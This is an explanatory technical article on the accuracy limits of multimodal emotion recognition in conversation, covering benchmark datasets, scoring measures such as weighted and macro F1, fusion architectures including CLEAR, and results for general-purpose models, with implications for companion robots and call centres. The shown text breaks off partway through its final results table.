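# Accuracy limits of automated emotion recognition, and what they mean for companion robots and customer service

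## What does an emotion recognition system do, and how is it scored?

Automated emotion recognition uses software to assign an emotion, or a numerical score for emotion, to a person based on their words, voice or face. It is part of affective computing, the field of computer science that studies how machines can detect and imitate emotion. Some systems work from a single photograph or recorded sentence. Machines that talk with people need emotion recognition in conversation, which assigns an emotion to each utterance in a dialogue. An utterance is one speaker's uninterrupted stretch of speech or text.

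### The task

The survey *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as assigning one label from a fixed list to each utterance in a dialogue between several speakers. For each utterance, the system receives up to three modalities, or channels of input: the transcript, the audio and the video. The designers choose the list of labels in advance, so a system whose list lacks "frustrated" will give a frustrated speaker the nearest available label, such as "anger" or "neutral".

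The surrounding dialogue is part of the input because many utterances mean little alone. "Yeah", "okay" and "no" can express almost any emotion, and Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2018) report in *MELD* that about 42% of the utterances in one widely used dataset have fewer than five words. They also found that DialogueRNN, then the leading model for the task, drew on later utterances as well as earlier ones. Software that scores finished recordings can do this too, but software that has to reply during a conversation can use only the earlier utterances.

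Voice and facial expression can convey emotion that the words alone miss. Poria and colleagues give the example of "This guy fell asleep!", which an earlier group of annotators, working only from the transcript, could label only as "non-neutral". Annotators who watched the clip, with the speaker's angry face and raised pitch, chose anger. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-modal Conversational Emotion Recognition with Deep Learning* (Shou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for software, which labels one acted utterance "neutral" from the text but "sad", the correct answer, from either the audio or the video.

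Some systems place the speaker on two numerical scales instead of choosing a category. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. (A third scale, dominance, runs from weak to strong.) Emotion categories can be placed on these scales. Marín, Marí and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations via Class-Wise Adaptive Modality Fusion*, averaged human ratings for each emotion in a set of acted dialogues and put them on a scale from 0 to 1. Anger and sadness both had a valence of 0.20, but anger had an arousal of 0.80 and sadness 0.30. Scales can also separate cases that share a label, such as cold and hot anger.

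Sentiment analysis is older and coarser than emotion recognition. It sorts text or speech into positive, negative and neutral, or grades it on a scale from negative to positive. Poria and colleagues derived sentiment labels from their emotion labels by counting joy as positive and anger, disgust, fear and sadness as negative. Surprise can be either, so people had to judge each case. Emotion labels can't be recovered from sentiment labels in the same way, because "negative" doesn't distinguish a caller who is furious about a bill from one who is frightened by it, and those two callers need different treatment.

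Researchers score a system by comparing its output with a reference label, the emotion recorded in the dataset as the correct answer. This label is usually the majority vote of a few people who watched or listened to the clip. It therefore records perceived emotion, the emotion observers attribute to a person, which may differ from felt emotion, the emotion the person has. Observers also often disagree with each other.

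### Four datasets

Most published accuracy figures come from a small number of collections of labelled speech. Four of them recur throughout the literature.

| Dataset | Material | Speakers | Labelled units | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Acted two-person dialogues | 10 | 10,039 turns | Emotions (usually six or four in tests); valence, arousal, dominance |
| MELD | Scenes from the sitcom *Friends* | Cast of the show | 13,708 utterances | Seven emotions; sentiment |
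| CMU-MOSEI | Opinion videos on YouTube | 1,000 | 23,453 sentences | Six emotions, each graded 0 to 3; sentiment |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcast speech | 3,641 identified | 267,905 turns | Eight emotions; valence, arousal, dominance |

*IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) is the oldest of these datasets. It records seven professional actors and three senior drama students in five sessions, each with one man and one woman. The pairs performed plays from memory and improvised around eight situations. Two of the situations resemble customer service: an airline has lost a passenger's bag and offers $50 for it, and a caller reaches a human operator after thirty minutes with a machine. The designers added frustration to the usual list of emotions because they expected applications to need it. Three students watched the videos in order and judged the emotion in each turn.

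Later researchers seldom use all of this. The common version keeps 7,433 utterances with six labels (happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited and frustrated), and a simpler one keeps four, typically anger, sadness, neutral and a happiness class that includes excitement. Researchers conventionally train on four sessions and test on the fifth, so a reported score often comes from only two speakers. This split has no separate portion for tuning. Marín and colleagues, following earlier practice, used the fifth session both to choose their settings and to report their results, which tends to inflate the scores.

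MELD has more speakers per scene and much shorter lines, averaging about eight words and 3.6 seconds. Poria and colleagues built it from 1,433 dialogues in the sitcom *Friends*. Three graduate students labelled every utterance as anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness or surprise while watching the video. If all three chose different labels for an utterance, the team discarded the whole dialogue. Marín and colleagues found that the speaker's emotion differs from that of their previous turn in 1,003 of the 1,864 test utterances that have a previous turn. In the IEMOCAP test session it differs in 410 of 1,561, so relying on the speaker's previous emotion works better there.

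*Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild* (Zadeh, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes CMU-MOSEI, a collection of 3,228 videos in which one person talks to the camera, so it contains no dialogue. The largest topic is reviews, of products and other things. Three crowd workers graded each sentence for sentiment, from −3 to +3, and separately for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. A sentence can therefore be rated mildly negative, rather sad and slightly angry at once, which a single label could not show.

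*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-year effort to collect spontaneous speech from 6,007 podcasts, in clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds. At least five people rated each clip, choosing a main emotion and scoring valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7. The eight emotion categories are MELD's seven plus contempt, with happiness in place of joy. Because most podcast speech is neutral, the team ran emotion recognition models over millions of clips and sent raters the ones likely to be emotional, so the corpus is richer in emotion than ordinary talk.

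To check for bias from this selection, Busso and colleagues built one test set without it, from 117 podcasts. In that set, 46% of the clips were neutral, 3.6% angry and 0.8% fearful. Another test set has exactly 400 clips for each of the eight emotions, and the team keeps its labels private so that nobody can train on them.

### How the scores work

The simplest measure is accuracy:

accuracy = correct predictions / all predictions

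Its weakness is that a common emotion can carry the whole score. The other measures start from counts for one emotion at a time. Take anger. Precision is the share of the utterances flagged as angry that really have the reference label "anger". Recall is the share of the utterances labelled "anger" that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

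F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A system therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging everybody (high recall, poor precision) or by flagging only the most obvious case (high precision, poor recall). If a system never outputs an emotion that occurs in the test, its F1 for that emotion counts as zero.

With C emotions, N test utterances and n utterances whose reference label is a given emotion, three averages follow:

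unweighted accuracy = (sum of the recalls of all emotions) / C

macro F1 = (sum of the F1 scores of all emotions) / C

weighted F1 = sum over all emotions of (n / N) × F1

Unweighted accuracy and macro F1 give every emotion equal weight, however rare, while weighted F1 weights each emotion by its frequency. Papers on speech often call ordinary accuracy "weighted accuracy" to distinguish it from unweighted accuracy. Some also report micro F1, which pools the counts for all emotions before computing a single F1. When every utterance gets exactly one label from the list, micro F1 equals ordinary accuracy.

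Accuracy can be much higher than average recall across labels, as the MELD dataset shows. Its test set has 2,610 utterances: 1,256 neutral, 402 joy, 345 anger, 281 surprise, 208 sadness, 68 disgust and 50 fear. A program that always answered "neutral" would have 48% accuracy. Its recall would be 100% for neutral and 0% for the other six labels, an average of 14%.

accuracy = 1,256 / 2,610 = 48.1%

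For the neutral class, precision is also 48.1%, because 1,256 of the system's 2,610 "neutral" answers are right. Recall is 100%, because it labels every neutral utterance correctly.

F1 for neutral = 2 × 0.481 × 1 / (0.481 + 1) = 0.650

F1 for each of the other six emotions = 0

weighted F1 = 0.481 × 0.650 = 31.3%

macro F1 = 0.650 / 7 = 9.3%

unweighted accuracy = (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 7 = 14.3%

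So a program that labels every utterance neutral gets nearly half of the answers right. An improved version might find all 50 fearful utterances with no false alarms, but still label everything else neutral.

| Measure | Always "neutral" | "Neutral", plus perfect on fear |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Weighted F1 | 31.3% | 33.6% |
| Unweighted accuracy | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Macro F1 | 9.3% | 23.7% |

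Perfect detection of fear might be the most valuable thing a system could offer a worried customer or a lonely user. It adds about two points to accuracy and to weighted F1, but more than fourteen to the other two measures. The right measure depends on what the system is for, and accuracy and weighted F1 are poor choices for a developer who cares about rare emotions.

Papers on MELD and IEMOCAP still report weighted F1 as their main score. Marín and colleagues give the usual reason, that both datasets are heavily imbalanced. Weighted F1 handles imbalance better than accuracy does: the empty program scores 48.1% on accuracy but 31.3% on weighted F1. But weighted F1 still gives fear only 1.9% of the total weight (50/2,610), compared with one seventh under macro F1. Researchers who work on MSP-Podcast have tended to prefer macro F1. A 2024 competition on that corpus ranked entries by macro F1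 on a test set with balanced emotions, according to *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024), a paper by one of the entrants.

The mix of emotions in a test also determines the baseline against which a score should be judged. In the six-emotion version of IEMOCAP, the most frequent label is "frustrated", with 1,849 of the 7,433 utterances in Shou and colleagues' count. A program that always answered "frustrated" would reach 24.9% accuracy and 9.9% weighted F1 over the whole set, while one that always gave the most frequent label on MELD would reach 48.1% and 31.3%. On the balanced MSP-Podcast test, which has eight emotions, always answering "neutral" yields 12.5% accuracy and a macro F1 of 2.8%. A weighted F1 of 70% therefore represents a different improvement over the baseline on each dataset, and it doesn't show how the system would do on a population with a different mix of emotions.

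Valence and arousal are numbers, so counting right answers does not work for them. The common measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, which compares a system's scores x with the human ratings y:

CCC = 2 × covariance(x, y) / (variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

The concordance correlation coefficient reaches 1 only when the system's ratings match the human ratings exactly. A system that rated everyone two points too cheerful could still have a perfect ordinary correlation, but its concordance score would be lower because the denominator includes the squared difference between the two average ratings. A system that gives every speaker the middle of the scale scores exactly 0, because its ratings have no covariance with the human ones.

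A wrong label matters more in two uses of these systems. A companion robot, a device sold to keep a person company, can adapt what it says and how it says it to the emotion its software assigns to the user. A call centre can use similar software to score calls after they end or to route a caller to a different agent during the call.

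## How does a system combine words, voice and face?

Most systems process an utterance in the same order. They obtain a transcript, find the speaker's face in the video, and convert the words, sound and images into lists of numbers. They add information from earlier turns, merge the lists in a step called fusion, and calculate a probability for each emotion. Older designs use a separate network for most of these steps, while newer ones use one large model for much of the work.

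### Preparing the words, the sound and the face

IEMOCAP and MELD come with transcripts, so researchers who test on them usually skip speech recognition. A call centre or a robot has to transcribe speech itself, and any errors affect every later step. Supplied transcripts can be wrong too. Wang and Beigi (2025), in *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning*, ran MELD's audio through the speech recogniser Whisper and compared the output with the official transcripts. For one clip, the official transcript was "Yeah!" and Whisper's was "Yeah, it really has been great, too." They removed clips where the two differed too much.

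An encoder then turns the transcript into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. *DialogueGCN* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2019) used a small network that scanned three, four and five words at a time and reduced each utterance to 100 numbers. Current systems use language models already trained on large amounts of text. Dutta, Balaji and Ganapathy (2026), in *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, adapted LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to serve as the encoder.

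Older audio encoders computed fixed measurements of the voice, such as pitch and loudness. Newer ones are networks that learn from large collections of speech. Some produce a separate vector for each short slice of the recording, which is useful because a voice can change within a sentence. Wang and Beigi used one vector per utterance, taken from speaker-recognition software, and listed this as a limitation.

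When several people are in a video, the software has to work out whose face belongs to the voice. Active speaker detection does this by checking which face moves in time with the sound, but it often fails outside clean recordings. *M3ED* (2022), which presents a collection of dialogues from Chinese television series, reports that detectors trained on clean English data did worse on its scenes. It used the faces that the detector had matched with high confidence as reference pictures for identifying the speaker in the remaining frames. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis in Multi-Party Conversation Contexts* (2025) describes a similar procedure for MELD, with a library of the characters' faces.

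Wang and Beigi used identity alone to find the speaker's face. They built a reference vector for each of 352 speakers, took one frame per second from each clip, and chose the face closest to the reference. If no face was close enough, even slightly earlier or later in the clip, they discarded the utterance. After all their checks, 10,244 of MELD's 13,708 utterances remained, so about a quarter lacked a matching transcript, usable sound or a visible speaker. This method suits a sitcom cast, or a household whose faces a robot has already stored, but it doesn't work for strangers.

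Few systems process every frame. A common choice is a handful of evenly spaced ones, and a brief expression can fall between them.

### Separate encoders, then fusion

The oldest design encodes text, audio and video separately and merges the results. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, distinguish two stages at which early systems did the merging. In feature-level fusion, the system joins the vectors for all three and passes the result to one classifier. In decision-level fusion, each modality has its own classifier, and the system combines their predictions. Neural networks later replaced hand-designed measurements, and trainable layers took over the merging.

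Feature-level fusion lets the classifier learn combinations, such as cheerful words in a flat voice, but a weak modality can add noise to a strong one. Decision-level fusion protects the strong modality and can miss the combinations. Dutta and colleagues tried to get both benefits. Their system has three sub-networks, which they call experts: one for speech, one for text, and one that merges the two. Each gives every emotion a score. A small gating network then calculates three weights for the utterance, which add up to 1:

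final score = w(speech) × speech score + w(text) × text score + w(both) × merged score

In one system, merging the modalities earlier, as vectors instead of scores, lowered weighted F1 by about 2.6 points on IEMOCAP and 0.6 on MELD. Marín and colleagues gave each combination of modality and emotion its own weight, which worked better than using one weight per modality.

The last step is nearly the same everywhere. A function called softmax turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

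probability of an emotion = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all emotions

The system outputs the emotion with the highest probability. An utterance scored 40% anger and 38% sadness therefore gets the same label as one scored 95% anger, and the two results look identical unless the software also passes on the probabilities.

### Keeping track of the dialogue

These designs can treat each utterance in isolation, which fails when the emotion depends on context, as with a bare "okay". *DialogueRNN* (Majumder, Poria and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a recurrent network, which processes the turns in order and updates stored vectors after each one. These vectors represent the conversation as a whole, each speaker, and the emotion of the latest turn. When somebody speaks, the network weights earlier moments of the conversation by their relevance to the new utterance. It uses the result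 to update that speaker's vector and leaves the other speakers' vectors unchanged. It then computes the emotion of the new turn from the speaker's vector and the emotion vector of the previous turn.

Majumder and colleagues tested the parts of DialogueRNN on IEMOCAP, mostly with text alone. Removing the speaker vectors lowered F1 by 4.3 points, and removing the emotion vector lowered it by 2.5. A version that also used later turns raised F1 from 59.9% to 62.8%, and adding audio and video to that version changed the score by only 0.2 points. DialogueRNN was right on 69.2% of turns where the speaker's emotion was the same as in their previous turn, but on only 47.5% where it had changed. This matters for call centres, because the moment when a calm caller becomes angry is one of the most useful to catch.

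A recurrent network also tends to lose information over long conversations, and IEMOCAP's dialogues average about 50 utterances. Ghosal and colleagues replaced the running memory with a graph, in which each utterance is a node connected to the ten utterances before it and the ten after it. Each connection's type depends on who spoke each of the two utterances and which came first, so two speakers give 2 × 2² = 8 types. The network updates each utterance's vector with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, using a separate learned transformation for each type. An angry reply from the other person can therefore affect the prediction differently from the speaker's own earlier anger.

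DialogueGCN, a graph model that uses only text, scored 64.2% on IEMOCAP, against 62.8% for DialogueRNN, and 58.1% on MELD, against 57.0%. Shrinking its window from ten turns on each side to four lowered the IEMOCAP score to 59.4%. It correctly labelled one "okay" as frustrated because of the turns around it, but mislabelled "ok. yes" because the frustration showed in a high-pitched voice and a frown. Later graph models add voice and face. *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that text was its strongest single input and that combining all three worked best.

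### Asking a large model for a label

Multimodal large language models combine words, voice and face internally, so they need no fusion step designed for emotion. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Encoders turn images and sound into vectors, and small adapter networks convert these into the format that the language model uses for words. The model receives them along with the transcript and an instruction, such as a request to choose one emotion from a list, and generates its answer piece by piece.

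*When Audio and Video Mislead* (2026) uses this arrangement zero-shot, without any training on the test dataset. Its three open models, among them Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, receive the utterance and up to ten earlier ones, with speaker information. A developer can change the list of emotions by rewriting the instruction, whereas the older designs need retraining.

Zhang and colleagues report broad agreement that zero-shot models do worse on emotion than on other multimodal tasks, and that training them on emotion data helps. The gain varies by dataset. In their comparison of published methods, the zero-shot method reached 56.2% accuracy on EmoSet, a collection of images labelled by the emotion they evoke, and the trained method reached 83.4%. On Emotion6, a smaller collection, the same two methods reached 54.2% and 57.8%.

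### A worked case: CLEAR

In *CLEAR*, Zhu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) adapt a large model to the task and then combine it with separate encoders. They reason that a model may pick up the right emotional cues and still generate the wrong label, so CLEAR uses the numbers inside the model and ignores the label it would write.

The first half of the system produces a context vector:

1. Active speaker detection finds the speaker's face, and the system takes four evenly spaced frames of it.
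2. An audio model, Qwen2-Audio-7B, writes a short description of the voice, covering features such as pitch, energy, pauses and sighs.
3. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives the frames, the description, the transcript and up to ten earlier utterances with speaker names. No later turns go in.
4. The system takes the 4,096 numbers in the model's last layer just before it would begin its answer.

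The team first trained the vision-language model to output the reference label using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The second half returns to the utterance itself, because a short "Fine." can get lost among ten earlier turns. RoBERTa, a smaller language model, encodes only the current words, and the speech network emotion2vec encodes only the current sound, slice by slice. The system converts all the vectors to a common length of 512 numbers. It then uses the context vector to decide which slices of sound matter most and averages them accordingly. Fusion follows this formula:

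v* = LayerNorm(v + a × (t − v) + b × (e − v))

- v is the context vector from the vision-language model.
- t is the vector for the words of the current utterance.
- e is the vector for the sound of the current utterance.
- t − v and e − v are the residuals, the differences between the text or audio evidence and the context.
- a and b are weights between 0 and 1. A small network calculates them afresh for every utterance from v, t and e.
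- LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard range.
- v* is the fused vector, which goes to the final classifier.

Rearranging the terms makes the effect easier to follow:

v* = LayerNorm((1 − a − b) × v + a × t + b × e)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the mixture before rescaling is 60% context, 10% words and 30% sound. When both weights are near zero, the mixture is almost entirely context. The network sets a and b independently, so they can add up to more than 1, and the formula then subtracts some of the context.

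Zhu and colleagues compared this formula with simpler ones, averaging over five training runs. Joining the three vectors end to end and passing them to a small network lowered macro F1 by 1.1 points on IEMOCAP and 1.5 on MELD. Using the same a and b for every utterance lowered it by 1.8 and 2.9 points. Training the vision-language model on emotion labels had a much larger effect, raising the macro F1 of a classifier that used only the model's internal numbers by 9.3 points on IEMOCAP and 13.5 on MELD.

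They also removed the inputs one at a time:

| Input removed from CLEAR | Loss on IEMOCAP (macro F1 points) | Loss on MELD (macro F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue history | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Face frames | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Written description of the voice | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Separate encoding of the current words | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Separate encoding of the current sound | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Several of the MELD losses are about as large as the variation between training runs, so their ranking is unreliable. The loss from removing the history is much larger than that variation, but it may be somewhat inflated. The team did not retrain the vision-language model without history, so the shortened prompts differed from those it was trained on.

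CLEAR runs four sizeable networks plus face detection for every utterance. A robot would need the result before its next reply, but Zhu and colleagues computed these outputs in advance and say that CLEAR's efficiency in longer, changing conversations is still untested. Smaller encoders may be enough. Dutta and colleagues replaced their large speech and text models, about 14 billion parameters in total, with encoders that have about 750 million. Weighted F1 went from 70.9% to 71.1% on IEMOCAP and from 69.5% to 68.4% on MELD.

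### Which signal carries the information?

Text is the most informative signal in most tests, but its lead varies widely. Zhu and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the words and the sound of each utterance. On the IEMOCAP dataset, the macro F1 was 65.9% for words and 62.6% for sound. On the MELD dataset, it was 49.0% for words and 27.9% for sound. The sound-only classifier was 50.1% accurate on MELD, two percentage points better than answering "neutral" every time.

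Wang and Beigi tried more combinations on their cleaned data, with four emotions for IEMOCAP and seven for MELD:

| Input | MELD, weighted F1 | IEMOCAP, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 57.9% | 66.0% |
| Video | 41.8% | 51.7% |
| Video + audio | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| Text + video | 60.9% | 71.3% |
| Text + audio | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Text + audio + video | 64.3% | 74.1% |

Video alone is the weakest input in the table, which has no row for audio alone. *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2025) reports scores for all three inputs separately, using a different system. Weighted F1 on MELD was 66.1% for text, 47.3% for audio and 37.8% for video. The corresponding scores on IEMOCAP were 68.7%, 48.4% and 32.5%. In Wang and Beigi's results, text and audio together came within 2.2 points of the full system on MELD and 1.5 on IEMOCAP, which suggests that the lack of video on a telephone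 call reduces performance only slightly.

Wang and Beigi blame the weak video results on compressed television footage, subtle expressions, and frames that miss the peak of an expression. Their face encoder may also have contributed, because it comes from face-recognition software, which is meant to identify a person whatever their expression. They argue that such software still captures fine facial movements.

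The choice of encoder affects the ranking on IEMOCAP. Audio alone reached a weighted F1 of 48.4% in *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* and 65.3% in CLEAR's test with emotion2vec. Dutta and colleagues found that speech scored higher than text on the same dataset, 59.7% to 55.3%, when their encoders processed single utterances without context. But large speech models can also extract words from the sound, so these scores don't measure tone of voice alone.

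A better audio encoder made little difference on MELD. CLEAR's encoder scored 47.2%, almost the same as the 47.3% above. Removing text from a MELD system therefore hurts its performance substantially. *MVFA* (2026), which adapts a language model to the task, reports a weighted F1 of 35.4% and an accuracy of 47.2% from video and audio together. Always answering "neutral" would be more accurate. In Dutta and colleagues' system, the gating network gave the text expert the most weight on MELD and the merged expert the most on IEMOCAP.

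Much of this difference comes from the recordings. IEMOCAP has two actors at a time, with longer turns and clear sound. MELD's lines are short, several people may be in the scene, and the speaker may be off camera. MELD's annotators watched the clips, so the weak audio and video results don't come from labelling the text alone. The task also matters. On MUStARD, a set of television clips labelled for sarcasm, *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) reports 82.6% from audio and video alone, against 83.3% with text added. Sarcastic words often mean the opposite of what the speaker intends, so the speaker's voice and face have to show the real meaning.

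The value of earlier turns also depends on the dataset and the system's other inputs. In Ghosal and colleagues' text-only tests of DialogueGCN, modelling the dialogue raised F1 from 48.2% to 64.2% on IEMOCAP but only from 55.0% to 58.1% on MELD, where conversations average ten utterances and many have more than five speakers. In CLEAR, removing the history lowered weighted F1 by 1.6 points on IEMOCAP and 3.1 on MELD. The two experiments differ in several ways, including DialogueGCN's use of later turns. History probably helped CLEAR less on IEMOCAP partly because CLEAR gets from the actors' voices much of what a text-only system has to infer from the surrounding turns.

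## How accurate are the best systems on standard benchmarks?

The best systems trained on the standard datasets reach a weighted F1 of about 77% on IEMOCAP and 70% to 72% on MELD. General-purpose models without that training do much worse on MELD, and some score about as low as a program that always answers "neutral". Papers test in different ways, so a higher score sometimes reflects an easier test.

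### Scores on IEMOCAP and MELD

Zhu and colleagues compared CLEAR, the system in the worked case above, with 16 others. The table shows CLEAR and nine of the others. MM-DFN, M2FNet, PCGNet and CSS are conventional systems with separate encoders and a fusion step. InstructERC, DialogueLLM, DialogueMMT, BeMERC and Causal-ERC adapt a large language model, and CLEAR combines the two approaches. The scores are for the fifth session of IEMOCAP, with six emotions, and MELD's official test set. A dash means no macro F1 is available.

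| System | Year | IEMOCAP, weighted F1 | IEMOCAP, macro F1 | MELD, weighted F1 | MELD, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-DFN | 2022 | 68.2% | 66.6% | 64.0% | 46.5% |
| M2FNet | 2022 | 69.9% | 69.5% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| InstructERC | 2023 | 71.4% | – | 69.2% | – |
| PCGNet | 2024 | 69.6% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 47.6% |
| DialogueLLM | 2025 | 69.9% | – | 71.9% | – |
| DialogueMMT | 2025 | 72.7% | 71.7% | 70.7% | 56.7% |
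| BeMERC | 2025 | 74.9% | 73.5% | 69.8% | 54.4% |
| CSS | 2026 | 71.4% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.8% |
| Causal-ERC | 2026 | 71.9% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 56.9% |
| CLEAR | 2026 | 77.1% | 76.4% | 70.1% | 57.5% |

Between 2022 and 2026, the best weighted F1 in this comparison rose from 69.9% to 77.1% on IEMOCAP and from 66.7% to 71.9% on MELD. Macro F1 on MELD rose by almost ten points because newer systems handle rare emotions much better.

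Large language models account for almost all of the gain on MELD. The eight conventional systems in the full comparison have weighted F1 scores between 64.0% and 66.7%, and those from 2026 do no better than M2FNet did in 2022. The eight earlier systems that use a large language model score between 67.6% and 71.9%. The two groups' scores overlap on IEMOCAP. MELD's lines are short and its sound and video are hard to use, so a system probably gains most there from understanding dialogue better. Large language models may also have an advantage because the scripts of *Friends* are easy to find online and were probably in their training data.

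Small differences in the table mean little. Zhu and colleagues trained CLEAR and four of the conventional systems five times each and averaged the results, but copied the other scores from the original papers. The standard deviation of CLEAR's weighted F1 across runs was 0.2 points on IEMOCAP and 0.4 on MELD. CMERC, a system from 2024, had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on IEMOCAP. DialogueMMT, Causal-ERC and CLEAR are therefore roughly tied on MELD, where their scores are within 0.6 points of each other.

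Many published improvements are small. In September 2026, Marín and colleagues added measurements of facial geometry, such as the positions of landmarks on the face, to the usual image features. This raised weighted F1 by 4.4 points on IEMOCAP but only 0.3 on MELD. Letting the weight of each modality vary by emotion then added 0.25 points on IEMOCAP and 0.17 on MELD.

### Common and rare emotions

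The overall score on MELD does not reflect how widely F1 varies between emotions. The table lists the F1 for each emotion, from the most common to the rarest.

| Emotion | Test utterances | M2FNet (2022) | DialogueMMT (2025) | CLEAR (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,256 | 80.1% | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| Joy | 402 | 65.5% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Anger | 345 | 55.3% | 62.4% | 61.4% |
| Surprise | 281 | 58.7% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
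| Sadness | 208 | 47.0% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Disgust | 68 | 25.2% | 38.8% | 43.4% |
| Fear | 50 | 3.5% | 33.7% | 39.6% |

Neutral utterances contribute 39.4 of CLEAR's 70.1 points of weighted F1, because they make up 48.1% of the test set and are the easiest to label. The weighted average F1 is 59.0% over the other six emotions, which are mostly what call centres and companion robots need to recognise.

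Scores for fear have improved a lot but are still low. In 2022, M2FNet had the highest weighted F1 of the eight conventional systems, but its F1 for fear was 3.5%. A system would get that score by flagging eight utterances as fearful and being right about one of them. CLEAR scores 39.6%. If it flagged 50 utterances as fearful, for example, it would be right about roughly 20 of them and miss 30 other fearful ones.

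The test set is also too small to measure recognition of fear precisely. A system that finds 20 of the 50 fearful utterances has a measured recall of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. Zhu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.9 points for CLEAR's F1 on fear, but this covers only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from having only 50 test utterances.

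Anger, the emotion that matters most to many call centres, has more test data and a middling F1 score of 61.4%. If precision and recall are equal, nearly four in ten of the system's anger flags are wrong, and it misses nearly four in ten angry utterances.

F1 scores vary less between emotions on IEMOCAP, where the rarest label still has 143 test utterances. CLEAR's F1 is 86.6% for sad, 81.4% for excited, 78.8% for neutral, 72.2% for angry, 71.3% for frustrated and 68.2% for happy.

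### General-purpose models

Few companies have thousands of labelled conversations, so many will use a general-purpose model without further training. Four recent benchmarks test how well that works.

In *MME-Emotion*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 6,500 clips from the test portions of existing datasets, with tasks ranging from acted emotion to noisy recordings and clips with several emotions at once. A language model split each answer into steps, and a second one, GPT-4o, compared the last step with the reference label. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recognition score, 39.3%, and the average was 29.4%. Some small models specialised in audio or in people scored nearly as high as Gemini. Audio-Reasoner scored 38.1% and HumanOmni 36.0%, both with about seven billion parameters. Gemini and the GPT models received no sound in this test, so the result probably understates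 what Gemini could do.

*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models zero-shot on 13 tasks in three groups: basic recognition, conversation, and social understanding, which covers humour, sarcasm and the reasons for laughter.

| Model | Average | Conversation | Basic recognition | Social understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.4 | 19.8 | 23.1 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.3 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
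| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 | 53.4 | 61.4 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 65.5 | 56.2 | 62.0 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.5 | 62.3 | 69.3 | 80.0 |

Every model in the table scores far above chance, and newer ones are better overall, but the gains are uneven. Google's Flash models, its lighter and cheaper line, improved by almost ten points on social understanding over three versions but by less than one point on conversation. Gemini 3.0 Pro scores about six points higher than 3.0 Flash on conversation, so a stronger model can eliminate some of the remaining errors.

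The conversation score averages five very different tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 64.2% on six emotions in Chinese dialogues, 70.9% and 71.9% on two tests of positive, neutral and negative sentiment, and 48.7% on MELD. It scored 11.1% on the fifth test, which requires the model to name both an emotion and an intention, such as consoling or suggesting.

*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) tested 16 models on 2,524 videos. Some videos show people expressing emotion, and others are likely to evoke it in a viewer. On the first kind, models answered questions such as whether a given emotion is present. The open model Qwen3.5-VL-9B scored 62.4%, GPT-5.4 61.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57.8%, against 40.1% for guessing. Questions about a single video were much easier than those comparing two. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 70.4% on single-video questions and 52.1% on comparisons.

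Gao and colleagues also let models name emotions in their own words and scored how closely their lists matched the reference list. GPT-5.4 did best on expressed emotion, with 53.3%. When rating emotion on numerical scales, the open model Qwen3-Omni ranked expressive clips much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for valence and 0.65 for arousal (1 means identical order). A scale may therefore be more useful than a list of emotions to a developer who only needs to know whether a user sounds more or less pleased than before.

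*UEmo-D1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest and broadest of these comparisons. The researchers assembled 41 test sets in six groups, including faces, voices, conversations and social media posts. They also trained their own model, UEmo-D1, on 977,270 examples. It has only three billion parameters and picks an option directly instead of writing out its reasoning. The table compares its accuracy with that of four models without this training. The IEMOCAP test uses four emotions and only the audio.

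| Model | MELD, seven emotions | IEMOCAP, four emotions | Ten conversation tests | All six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEmo-D1 | 68.8% | 73.6% | 77.6% | 75.6% |
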